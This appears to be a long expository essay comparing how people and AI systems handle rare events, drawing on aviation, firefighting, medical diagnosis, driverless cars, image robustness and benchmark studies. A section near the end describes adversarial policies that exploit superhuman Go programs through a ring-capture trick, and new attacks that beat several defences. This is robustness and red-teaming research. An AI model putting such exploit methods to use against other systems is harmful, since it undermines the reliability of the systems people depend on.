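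In 2018, the Dutch group that ran the surprise-stall experiment tested whether more varied practice would help. Twenty airline pilots, in two groups of ten, practised in a simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Each pilot flew 14 short runs with engine or rudder failures, about half an hour in total. One group knew beforehand what would fail, and practised each type of failure several times in a row under nearly identical conditions. The other group knew only that something would go wrong, and the type of failure, its timing, the side it affected and the wind kept changing.

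Both groups then faced a new problem. During a flight from an unfamiliar airport, one engine gradually lost most of its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land safely, the pilots had to realise that at low speed the other engine's thrust could roll the aircraft beyond their control. They had practised managing uneven thrust but not landing with it.

| | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
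|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at the critical speed | 56% | 19% |

Three pilots from the predictable group responded to the loss of control by adding power, which made it worse. The pilots with varied practice had taken longer to identify the failures during training, but they found the final problem easier to understand. Working out each failure for themselves seems to have taught them how thrust, speed and control are related.

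The benefit did not extend to every surprise. In a separate test, the airspeed indicator slowly drifted away from the true speed, a fault unrelated to uneven thrust. The two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they noticed the fault or how well they understood it. Varied practice seems to have improved the pilots' understanding of one kind of problem without making them better at handling surprises in general. The tests came soon after the practice, so the experiment cannot show whether the advantage lasts.

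For both the pilots and the racing drones, varied practice made performance look worse during training but greatly improved it in new conditions. An airline that judges its training by how smoothly pilots complete the drills could therefore choose the less effective programme, and so could an engineer who compares policies by their simulated scores.

### Quantity and variety

Ferede and colleagues gave all their policies the same amount of practice, so only variety can explain why one failed on the real course and the others flew it. The pilots in the 2018 experiment also had equal practice, and variety again made the difference. The evidence from Tartu also supports variety, but it is weaker. One policy trained on 630 years of simulated driving completed only 56 per cent of the distance on one set of CARLA routes, while another trained on 57 years completed 84 per cent. The two networks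 had different designs, which may account for the result.

People can therefore use much of what makes machine practice effective. Changing the order, timing and circumstances of the failures that pilots already rehearse takes some planning by instructors but few extra hours. Pilots would not need anything close to 9,500 years of practice, because people can learn a principle from a handful of examples.

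Being able to run many exercises is still an advantage when the list of foreseen events is long. If one exercise takes ten minutes, a pilot who spends 16 hours a year in the simulator can do 96. The pilot would need more than ten years to practise a thousand different failures once each, and would have forgotten many of the early ones by then. Driving software can practise all thousand in many variations before each release. Engineers can also run the 10,000 trials needed to estimate how often the software will fail in one of these situations, whereas no airline could put a crew through that many.

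Additional simulator runs help prepare for events nobody anticipated only if they teach the policy something that carries over to those events. People have an advantage here because they bring knowledge from outside the simulator. The pilots who landed after 14 practice runs already knew a great deal about aircraft, wind and engines. A machine that starts with comparable knowledge might also need less practice.

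## General knowledge of the world

Pilots bring *general knowledge of the world* to the simulator, which is broad knowledge of objects, causes and people that a person can apply to a case they have never practised. Cummings argued that machine learning lacks such knowledge. That is still true of a policy trained on a single task, but much less true of language models. Even so, a system can contain a fact and still fail to act on it.

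### How experts decide

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. In more than 80 per cent of the 156 decisions they examined, the commander had recognised a familiar kind of situation and immediately thought of a response that usually suits it. Fewer than 12 per cent showed any sign that the commander had compared two options, although textbooks described decisions as comparisons of options.

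Klein turned these findings into the *recognition-primed decision model*. An expert who recognises a situation has an idea of which details to watch, what should happen next, what they can hope to achieve and what to do first. If events contradict the expectation, the expert has to reinterpret the situation. If the action looks risky, the expert imagines carrying it out. When the imagined attempt goes wrong, they alter the plan or imagine another, and they settle for the first one that seems to work.

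In one of Klein's cases, a woman had fallen from a motorway bridge onto the metal supports of a road sign. The officer in charge mentally simulated lifting her in two kinds of rescue harness and saw that fitting either would be dangerous. The officer then imagined using a ladder belt, a strap that firefighters wear, and chose that, but did not foresee that she would slip through it because it was made for bigger people. A crew on a ladder below caught her.

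Klein's evidence comes from people's memories, and they may forget options they briefly considered and dropped. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who was better known for studying errors of judgement, agreed that an expert's intuition is reliable only if the environment is fairly regular and the expert has had plenty of practice with feedback. Rare events offer little regularity or practice, so an expert can recognise parts of one at most and has to improvise the rest.

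### United Airlines flight 232

On 19 July 1989, a DC-10 with 296 people on board was cruising over Iowa when its tail engine broke apart. Fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, and without hydraulic pressure the pilots could not move the rudder, the elevators or any other control surface. The designers had considered losing all three systems so unlikely that nobody had written a procedure for it.

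The crew first dealt with the part of the problem they recognised, shutting down the failed engine with the usual checklist. But the aircraft kept rolling to the right although the first officer had turned the control wheel fully to the left, which an engine failure alone would not cause. The hydraulic gauges read zero, which explained why the controls had no effect. Captain Alfred Haynes then drew on a partly similar situation. Every pilot of a multi-engined aircraft knows that uneven thrust turns it, which is normally a nuisance to correct with the rudder. Haynes used this effect deliberately, cutting the power of the left engine and raising that of the right, and the right wing came up.

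Dennis Fitch, a DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger, came forward to help and worked the two remaining throttles for most of the rest of the flight. He later recalled that he had studied a 1985 crash in Japan, in which a jumbo jet also lost its hydraulics and 520 people died, and had tried flying with only the throttles in a simulator. So one of the four people in the cockpit had some practice at handling a similar emergency.

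Keeping the aircraft level was harder than turning it. An aircraft that nobody can trim rises and falls in long waves, gaining speed as it descends and losing it as it climbs. A standard approximation gives the length of one wave:

period = π√2 × speed ÷ g

At 110 metres per second (about 215 knots), one wave lasts about 50 seconds. A jet engine also takes several seconds to change its thrust, so a correction based on where the nose was pointing came too late. The pilots had to predict where it would point next and act on that, which is mental simulation with the result following very soon after the forecast.

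The crew reached the runway at Sioux City 44 minutes after the engine failed, travelling at about 215 knots instead of the usual 140 or so. The right wing dropped just before touchdown and the aircraft broke up. 112 people died and 184 survived. The NTSB had other DC-10 pilots attempt the approach in a simulator. It concluded that airlines could not usefully train crews for it and that this crew had far exceeded reasonable expectations.

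NASA engineers later wrote software that steers an airliner by adjusting its engines. In August 1995 a test pilot used it to land an MD-11, the DC-10's successor. A computer could therefore do the job well once people had described it, as some critics of the Fitts list would have expected. But in 1989 somebody on board had to work out what needed to be done.

### What language models have to draw on

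A policy trained on a single task has nothing comparable to Haynes's background. Ferede and colleagues' racing drones were trained only to fly through gates. Gigaflow's policy learned to drive in a simulated world without floods, police officers or lost children. Such a policy has no other source of information about situations its simulator omitted.

Language models have a great deal of general knowledge. A person who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute will read about 660 million words in 60 years. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or roughly 17,000 times as many. Training text on this scale normally includes large numbers of accident reports, medical case histories and pilots' memoirs. *Vision-language models* learn from images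 as well as text, so they can connect some of this knowledge with what a camera records.

These models have trained on accounts of more rare events than any person has read about. But a model still has to find the right fact when it matters, just as Haynes had to pick out one fact about thrust from everything a pilot knows.

### Rare diseases

Doctors have a similar problem with rare diseases. There are more than 7,000, and most doctors will never see most of them. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares a system called DeepRare with five physicians, each with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases, on 163 cases from a hospital in Shanghai. DeepRare uses a language model and more than 40 tools to search articles, guidelines and earlier cases, and then to check its first guesses. The physicians could use search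 engines but no AI.

DeepRare's first guess was right in 64.4 per cent of cases, and the physicians' in 54.6 per cent on average. When each side could list up to five diseases, the figures were 78.5 and 65.6 per cent. Looking things up and checking them evidently added a lot to DeepRare's accuracy, as it would to a doctor's. Averaged over several collections of cases, DeepRare's first guess was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the best language model without DeepRare's tools.

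The test may have favoured the machine because both it and the physicians received a list of standard symptom terms instead of the doctor's original notes. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that their model, RaDaR, included the right disease among its top five for 67 per cent of patients at a Beijing hospital when it had the full records, and for 35 per cent when it had only the symptom terms. Physicians used to reading full notes may have been hindered at least as much by the missing detail.

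RaDaR is a language model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Its developers trained it on about 49,000 published cases and 105,000 artificial ones, a medical equivalent of simulated emergencies. They then ran a randomised trial with 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, of whom 76 finished. Each physician diagnosed five cases from their own specialty, using internet search either alone or with RaDaR. Those with RaDaR were more accurate by 21 percentage points. This is better evidence of practical value than a direct comparison of physicians' diagnoses with the model's, because it measures whether physicians recognise a good suggestion.

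The researchers also reviewed the records of 113 patients whose rare disease had taken several visits to identify. They gave RaDaR the notes available at each visit and let it list up to ten diseases. In 61 per cent of cases, the right disease was on the list before any doctor at the hospital had recorded suspecting it. In another 26 per cent it appeared at the same visit, and in 13 per cent RaDaR never listed it. The average lead was 1.6 visits, or nearly two months.

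All of those patients turned out to have a rare disease, which makes the test easier than daily practice. Suppose 1 in 100 of a clinic's patients has an undiagnosed rare disease, and a system names it early for 61 per cent of them but wrongly suggests one for 10 per cent of the others (an invented figure). Among 10,000 patients, it would name the disease early for 61 and wrongly suggest one for 990. RaDaR also depended on the doctors who had examined the patients and ordered the tests. Its answers were more likely to change from wrong to right when a new scan or procedure appeared in the record.

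Some results are weaker. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.*, and they got between 16 and 39 per cent right. No doctors attempted the same cases, so the scores may mostly reflect contrived plots. The newer models did 2.3 times as well as the older ones, and all four are now more than a year old.

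In diagnosis, then, AI no longer lacks general knowledge. The models even seem to have more of an advantage when a disease is rarer. In a large set of published cases, RaDaR led the next-best open model by about one percentage point on diseases that affect between one and five people in 10,000, and by about seven points on those that affect one in a million.

### Good predictions from a bad map

Knowing many facts is different from understanding how something works. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks of the kind used in language models on turn-by-turn directions between taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan, but gave them no map. The trained networks proposed legal turns nearly every time.

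Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the networks had learned the street plan. If two taxis reach the same junction by different routes and have the same destination, the same turns should be possible for both. The networks often treated such taxis as if they were in different places. The researchers reconstructed the map implied by a network's answers and found streets that do not exist, some of them passing over others.

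This hardly mattered on ordinary journeys. But when the researchers forced a detour at 1 per cent of turns, the network trained on the shortest routes completed only about two-thirds of its journeys. Networks trained on random wandering did much better, presumably because their training had already covered the places where a detour leads. Varied practice helped the pilots and the drones in the same way.

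A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), applied the idea to physics. Vafa and different colleagues trained a network on simulated planets until it predicted their orbits almost perfectly, then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity, but the forces it predicted were wrong. The formulas that best described them made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. Several leading language models of the time also failed to recover the law from examples.

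People can have a similar weakness, as when a driver knows only the usual way home. It matters for rare events because good performance in normal conditions can hide it completely. However, the two studies do not show that every network has a bad map. In early 2026, Ziming Liu and colleagues found in *From Kepler to Newton* that a similar network learned a form of Newton's law after a few changes to its training, including limiting it to the most recent positions. By then, language models had also begun to write down their picture of a situation and test it.

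### ARC-AGI-3

The most direct comparison of people and AI in situations new to both is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games published in March 2026. Chollet (2026) describes it as a test of how efficiently an agent adapts to something new without help from language or outside knowledge. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can take certain actions, without being told the rules or the goal. The player therefore has to experiment to learn how the game works, then plan what to do.

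People solved all of the games, though not every person solved every game. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, it counts the actions a typical successful player needed. An AI system scores 100 per cent if it completes every level in no more actions than that player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the target was originally the second-best human player's count, which left too much to luck, so the earliest scores may not be strictly comparable with later ones.

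In spring the best models could barely play ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored less than half of one per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The table shows later scores. The July figure comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*; the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*; and the December figures come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. A *harness* is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

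| 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness with the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two columns differ in what the model retains. In the standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example from July. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

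Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in crediting the harness with the near-perfect result, because a memory feature contains no information about the rules of a new game, and the human players also kept their memories from one move to the next. The standard harness is fairer for ranking models against each other, but the second column compares Astra with people on more equal terms. In that column, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

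Astra wrote notes in its own compact shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and the order of moves to make. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote a program to find a path through a maze, added rules for guards and moving patrols as it met them, and compared the program's predictions with what happened. Zeng and colleagues had earlier scored about 99 per cent on the public games by making older models work this way throughout, although their method used a different model to replay games that went badly and kept the better score. A model that works this way finds errors like those in the faulty street map as soon as a prediction fails. Klein saw fire commanders work similarly, imagining a plan, trying it and revising their view of the situation when it went wrong.

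The critic Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind, welcomed the result. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) added that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and predicted many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals. In these games, repeating an action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is seldom true of a fire or a damaged aircraft. The games also wait for the player's next move.

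### Knowledge and the time to use it

When a ball rolls into the street, a good driver slows down because a child may run after it. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate what language models could contribute to driving, since they already contain the relevant knowledge about children and balls. But the survey finds an unresolved conflict between reasoning in language, which is slow, and controlling a vehicle, which requires decisions within milliseconds.

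In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 short recordings of unusual situations, such as irregular roadworks, from the test cars of the driverless-car company Motional. They included a recording only if the unusual element had made the car act differently, such as by braking or changing lanes. People then checked written explanations of where everything was, what the car should do, and what would have happened if it had done something else.

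General vision-language models understood these scenes only roughly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73 per cent of the multiple-choice questions about movement correctly, but when a question required exact coordinates, its answer was close enough only 2 per cent of the time. It judged the consequences of alternative actions correctly in 38 per cent of cases. Extra training on the recordings helped smaller models a great deal, raising one from almost no correct coordinates to 46 per cent. Even so, hardly any model could predict another road user's position over the next five seconds to within a metre on average.

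The researchers also trained a planning model, with and without the explanations, and scored the paths it chose:

score = no collision × on the road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × likeness to the human driver)

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, and the result is multiplied by 100. A path that causes a collision or leaves the road loses points, however smooth it is. Training with the explanations raised the average score from 65 to 73. Much of the gain came from driving more like the person in the recording, which is not necessarily safer. But the average shortfall also fell from 7.9 to 3.75 points out of 100 for staying on the road, and from 5.1 to 3.75 for avoiding collisions. The test was not closed-loop, so it could not measure how the model copes when other vehicles react.

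The model gained all this without writing out any reasoning as it drove. Slow reasoning was more useful to it in training than on the road. A version trained to write out its reasoning before choosing a path scored 70.2, against 70.9 for the equivalent version that did not, and took 1.7 seconds per decision instead of 0.2. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 26 metres in 1.7 seconds and 3 metres in 0.2.

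Waymo similarly uses large "teacher" models to train smaller ones that are fast enough for the car's computer. It also uses vision-language models to interpret scenes, and gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. A car can usually slow down as it approaches such an officer, so it has more time to reason than when a child runs into the road.

People are also limited by time. The crew of United 232 had 44 minutes to experiment, but the pilot of Colgan 3407, close to a stall, had only seconds to apply the rule to lower the nose. In Klein's terms, recognition is fast and simulation is slow, so an expert with no time can rely only on recognition. Training moves knowledge from the slow process to the fast one, both for pilots and for Huang's planning model.

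### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It slowed but did not stop, and nobody was hurt. KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes the recall documents, which state that on faster roads the car may slow but not stop after "detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter from the US road safety regulator, lists 3,791 driving systems in the recall, covering two generations of Waymo's technology.

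Water on a road is easy to see but hard to judge. Cameras and laser scanners pick up its surface, not the road underneath, and a few centimetres of depth decide whether a car can cross. A car floats when it displaces its own weight. Suppose that it weighs 2,200 kilograms and its underside measures 8 square metres. Since a cubic metre of water weighs 1,000 kilograms, the depth h above the car's floor at which it floats is given by

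1,000 × 8 × h = 2,200

so h is about 0.28 metres. Moving water can push a car off the road well before that, because the tyres lose grip as the weight on them falls. The US National Weather Service warns that 12 inches (30 centimetres) of rushing water can carry away most cars.

Any current language model can explain this. The Waymo car also had the most important information, that the lane ahead was flooded and perhaps impassable, and it had time to slow down. But it failed to get from that information to the decision to stop. The driving models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested often failed at the same step with pedestrians.

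The public documents do not explain why the step failed. The software may have treated the water as a reason for caution, like a rough surface, when it should have treated it as a barrier. Or it may have given too much weight to the danger of being hit from behind if the car stopped on a fast road. That would fit the recall's restriction to faster roads, but it is only a guess.

Two months earlier, Waymo had shown its simulator producing a flooded cul-de-sac. Nothing public indicates whether the company used such scenes to train its cars for floods. The fault appeared on fast roads, and a cul-de-sac is a slow one. If Waymo's simulated floods were mostly on quiet streets, the company would have foreseen flooding in general but not flooding on fast roads.

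To keep its cars away from floodwater for the time being, Waymo restricted the weather conditions in which they operate, updated their maps and limited their access to areas prone to flash floods. These measures are sensible, but they rely on forecasts and on people knowing where floods occur, and they do not make the car better at judging the water in front of it. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when NHTSA wrote to it on 11 May.

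People often make this mistake of driving into floodwater, and with worse results. Sharon and Walker Ashley compiled 4,586 flood deaths in the United States between 1959 and 2005, excluding Hurricane Katrina's toll in Louisiana. About 63 per cent of the deaths involved vehicles. The hills around San Antonio and Austin were among the places with many deaths. In Australia, Andrew Gissing and colleagues watched drivers at flooded roads in the Shoalhaven area of New South Wales in August 2015, and 84 per cent drove through the water.

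Lack of knowledge explains little of why people drive onto flooded roads. The National Weather Service has been telling Americans to turn around at them for more than 20 years. Drivers slow down, look at the water and go in, perhaps because they think it is shallow, have seen another car get through, or want to get home. A driver who gets across also learns to treat flooded roads as safe, though the next one may not be.

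These figures measure different things, so they do not show that people handle flooded roads worse than Waymo's cars do. The 3,791 in the recall is the number of systems with the fault, most of which probably never encountered a flood. The 84 per cent of Australian drivers includes people who correctly judged that the water was shallow enough. A fair comparison needs the share of impassable roads that people and the cars each enter. Researchers would have to observe drivers at flooded roads of known depth, and Waymo would have to publish how many flooded lanes its cars had encountered and how often they had turned back.

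## How performance breaks down under unfamiliar conditions

Waymo's cars drive millions of miles without trouble, yet one drove into floodwater that it had detected. Breakdowns in performance can vary in *size* (how far performance falls), *suddenness* (how small a change in conditions can cause them), and *predictability* (how well an observer can tell in advance where they will happen). The common explanation that machines are brittle, whereas people get worse gradually as conditions get harder, mixes up these three properties. People and machines may differ in one of them and not in the others.

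### How a high average hides a failure

Training pushes down the sum of p(s) × e(s), where p(s) is a situation's share of the training and e(s) is the network's error in it. In use, the same errors count in different proportions:

average error in use = Σ u(s) × e(s)

Here u(s) is the situation's share of what the system encounters in use. An error that remained after training because p(s) was tiny causes harm once u(s) is larger.

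Cummings gives the example of a motorcycle lying on the ground after an accident, which vision software may not recognise as a motorcycle. Suppose that engineers test a network on 10,000 pictures of motorcycles, with these invented results:

| Motorcycles | Pictures | Recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 9,950 | 9,895 | 99.4% |
| Lying on the road | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

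The network misses nine out of ten fallen motorcycles but still scores 99 per cent overall. Correcting all 45 of those errors would raise the score by less than half a point, so engineers who look only at the average have little reason to try. If the car worked near a racetrack, where a fifth of the motorcycles it encountered were lying down, the same network's accuracy would fall to about 82 per cent (0.8 × 99.4 + 0.2 × 10), because it recognises 99.4 per cent of upright motorcycles but only 10 per cent of fallen ones.

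*Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that good test scores did not quickly lead to driverless cars because tests measure the average case, while driving requires a tolerable worst case. If American drivers make 100 decisions a mile and have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, only one decision in 10 billion is fatal, and a test with 10,000 pictures cannot measure reliability that high. Readers objected that drivers can correct most bad decisions before anything happens, and that engineers have spent a century making roads and cars more forgiving. The objection is a good one, because the one-in-10-billion figure leaves out mistakes that drivers corrected in time, whereas a picture test counts every first mistake.

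### Features that go along with the right answer

A small p(s) explains why training leaves an error uncorrected. The error itself often comes from a feature that accompanied the right answer in training without being essential to it. A toy network shows how this happens:

score = a × (two wheels in line) + b × (a rider sitting upright)

Each bracket ranges from 0, if the feature is absent, to 1, if it is clearly present. The network reports a motorcycle when the score is above 2. If every motorcycle in training has both features, a = 3 and b = 1 give a score of 4, and so do a = 1 and b = 3, so the training examples don't favor either pair of weights. But a fallen motorcycle without a rider scores 3 with the first pair, so the network reports it, and 1 with the second, so the network misses it.

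The same network shows why failure can be abrupt. Suppose it uses the second pair of weights and fog gradually hides the rider. As the rider's bracket drops from 1 to 0.4, the score falls from 4 to 2.2, but the network still identifies a motorcycle. At 0.3, the score is 1.9 and the network no longer identifies one. The safety margin shrinks throughout, but someone watching only the network's answers would see no change until the motorcycle disappeared from the output.

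A change that people would ignore can also push an image across such a threshold. Cummings describes an experiment in which four black and white stickers on a stop sign made a vision algorithm classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The researchers had designed the stickers to cause this kind of error, so ordinary graffiti would seldom have the same effect.

### Distorted images since 2018

People and neural networks can be compared unusually closely on object recognition because they can take the same test. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared them on pictures altered in twelve ways, such as blurring, rotation and added visual noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as chair or dog. They did about as well as three leading networks when only the colours changed, and better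 on all the other alterations, often by a wide margin. When the noise was strong, one network classified almost every picture as a bottle.

The researchers then trained networks on the altered pictures. These networks beat people on the distortions they had trained on, but the benefit did not carry over to others. Two kinds of noise in the experiment look much alike to people. A network trained on every distortion except one of these recognised only 11 to 14 per cent of pictures with that noise. Guessing would give 6 per cent, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70 per cent. The evidence in 2018 therefore fitted Cummings's comparison with plugging a dyke one hole at a time.

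Three years later the picture had changed. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, and the best models did better than people on most of them. The largest improvement came from training on more pictures, up to 940 million instead of about one million. However, the models still failed on different pictures from the ones that people got wrong. The researchers measured this with *error consistency*:

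error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The person and the model agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, they will agree on 68 per cent of pictures by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree on 76 per cent, their error consistency is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be, 0.08 ÷ 0.32, or 0.25. A value of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same pictures.

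The larger training sets might have made the test familiar. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) pointed out that pictures collected from the web include plenty of blur and noise, so they invented six distortions that hardly ever occur there. One rebuilds a picture out of tiles that are other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They tested 58 models and 19 people, who had two and a half seconds to look. On three distortions, the best model and the best person did about equally well, although people were ahead when one of these was at its strongest. On the other three, the best model was far ahead.

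This removes much of the evidence that people cope better with strange images in general. But a car does not have the best of 58 models available for each condition, and a single model's accuracy can still fall sharply. One model recognised 99.8 per cent of normal pictures, but 88 per cent when the researchers varied the brightness in a checkerboard pattern, 45 per cent with the tiles and 25 per cent with the stickers. After training on the distortions, it recognised 67 per cent with the stickers, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information to recognise many more of them.

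People also struggle under some unfamiliar conditions. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human results from 2021 and found that people did not do clearly better than guessing in 11 of 65 conditions. People also have little advantage over models in naming how an image has been distorted. *DistortBench* (2026) reported 66 per cent accuracy for a majority vote of people and 62 per cent for the best of 18 models, a difference too small to be conclusive given the size of the human sample.

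### Altered questions in medicine

Language models do very well on ordinary medical exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four leading models of 2025 correctly answered between 95.6 and 97.2 per cent of 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing examination. The models could score this well by understanding the cases or by recognising familiar patterns of words, and altering the questions helps to show which.

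In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer to 68 multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", after a clinician had confirmed that the new answer was right. The six models they tested became substantially less accurate, according to a later summary in *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). No doctors took the test, and people also find "none of the above" awkward, so the drop alone does not show that models and people differ.

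In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested both physicians and language models. They wrote 100 questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient on blood-thinning drugs seems to have a brain haemorrhage, but the description also mentions that the patient was born without a brain. Five physicians averaged 66 per cent. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 per cent, and most models scored below 50.

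The questions targeted the expected weaknesses of language models, so they probably exaggerate the difference. The models are also two years old. A more lasting result comes from the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. The physicians scored 36 per cent on these and 73 per cent on the rest, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 51 per cent on these, almost the same as its overall score. Twenty questions are a small sample, but they suggest that a question's difficulty for doctors is a poor guide to its difficulty for models.

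Gourabathina and colleagues had ten physicians and five language models decide whether patients could look after themselves at home, should see a doctor in person, or needed a test or referral. The researchers changed only the way each case was written. Some versions changed or removed the patient's gender, and others made the description more colourful or more anxious. On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7 per cent of the time and the physicians 90.5 per cent. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by ten percentage points when the wording was colourful.

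The researchers then looked only at cases where the majority of physicians had made the same recommendation for both versions. In these cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while the models' fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points. The physicians' stability is partly a result of this selection, which excludes cases where their majority changed. Still, the models often changed their recommendations when most doctors saw no reason to. The effect varied too much among the five models to support strong conclusions about machines in general, and newer models have since overtaken all five.

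Tests of this kind need to distinguish a model that doesn't know a disease from one that knows it but clings to the usual answer. *MedEinst* (2026) does so by pairing an ordinary case with a near-identical twin in which a few details point to a different disease:

trap rate = twins given the ordinary diagnosis ÷ ordinary cases diagnosed correctly

Both numbers count only pairs whose ordinary case the model solved. Models fell into the trap by missing the decisive detail, stopping their reasoning too early, or identifying the detail but explaining it away. Doctors make all of these mistakes too.

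### Superhuman Go programs with a simple weakness

The board game Go provides the clearest case of excellent average performance alongside a glaring weakness. KataGo, a program that learned mainly through self-play, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. This opponent won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, even though amateurs could beat the opponent. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

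One of the researchers, an experienced player, learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. *Beyond the Board*, a later summary of the research, reports that amateurs can beat such programs this way.

For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring of stones. More computing helped little. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

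In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer traced the weakness to the rarity of ring-shaped groups in self-play training. The network had too few examples to learn from, and what it had learned about other groups did not carry over well enough. The developer found a similar cause for a second weakness, which involves a rule against repeating earlier positions. In more than 99.9 per cent of positions, it makes no difference which version of the rule applies. In the few where the version decides the game, the network made the same predictions whichever one applied.

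Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its practice, at first in 0.08 per cent of games. The researchers also put a program through nine rounds of training against ever newer opponents, and they built a Go program on a different type of network. All three resisted the original opponent almost completely, but new opponents, each trained against a particular defence, could still win:

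| Defence | Wins for a new opponent when the program examines 512 positions a move | Wins when it examines 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-made ring positions | 91% | 56% |
| Nine rounds against newer opponents | 81% | 42% |
| Different type of network | – | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The opponent that had won 81 per cent of games won only 4 per cent once the program examined 4,096 positions a move, and a different opponent, which needed far more training, won the 42 per cent. *ResTNet* (2024) also reports a significant improvement from combining two types of network, though against an opponent that had not adapted to the change. Still, most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A person would see only slight differences between them and find them about equally easy to stop, but the program had to learn its defence almost case by case.

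These opponents searched for the system's weak spots, which traffic and weather don't do. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years with no known case of anyone exploiting the ring, so ordinary play rarely leads to it. The Go results show that an excellent system can have a crude weakness, but not how often a car or a medical system would run into one.

### Do people decline gradually?

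Averaging can make sudden failures look gradual. Suppose a person stops recognising each of 100 pictures at an exact level of blur, but that level differs for every picture. The person's average accuracy will fall smoothly as the blur increases, even though each failure was sudden. The smooth human curves in the image experiments are therefore weak evidence that people fail gradually in any one case.

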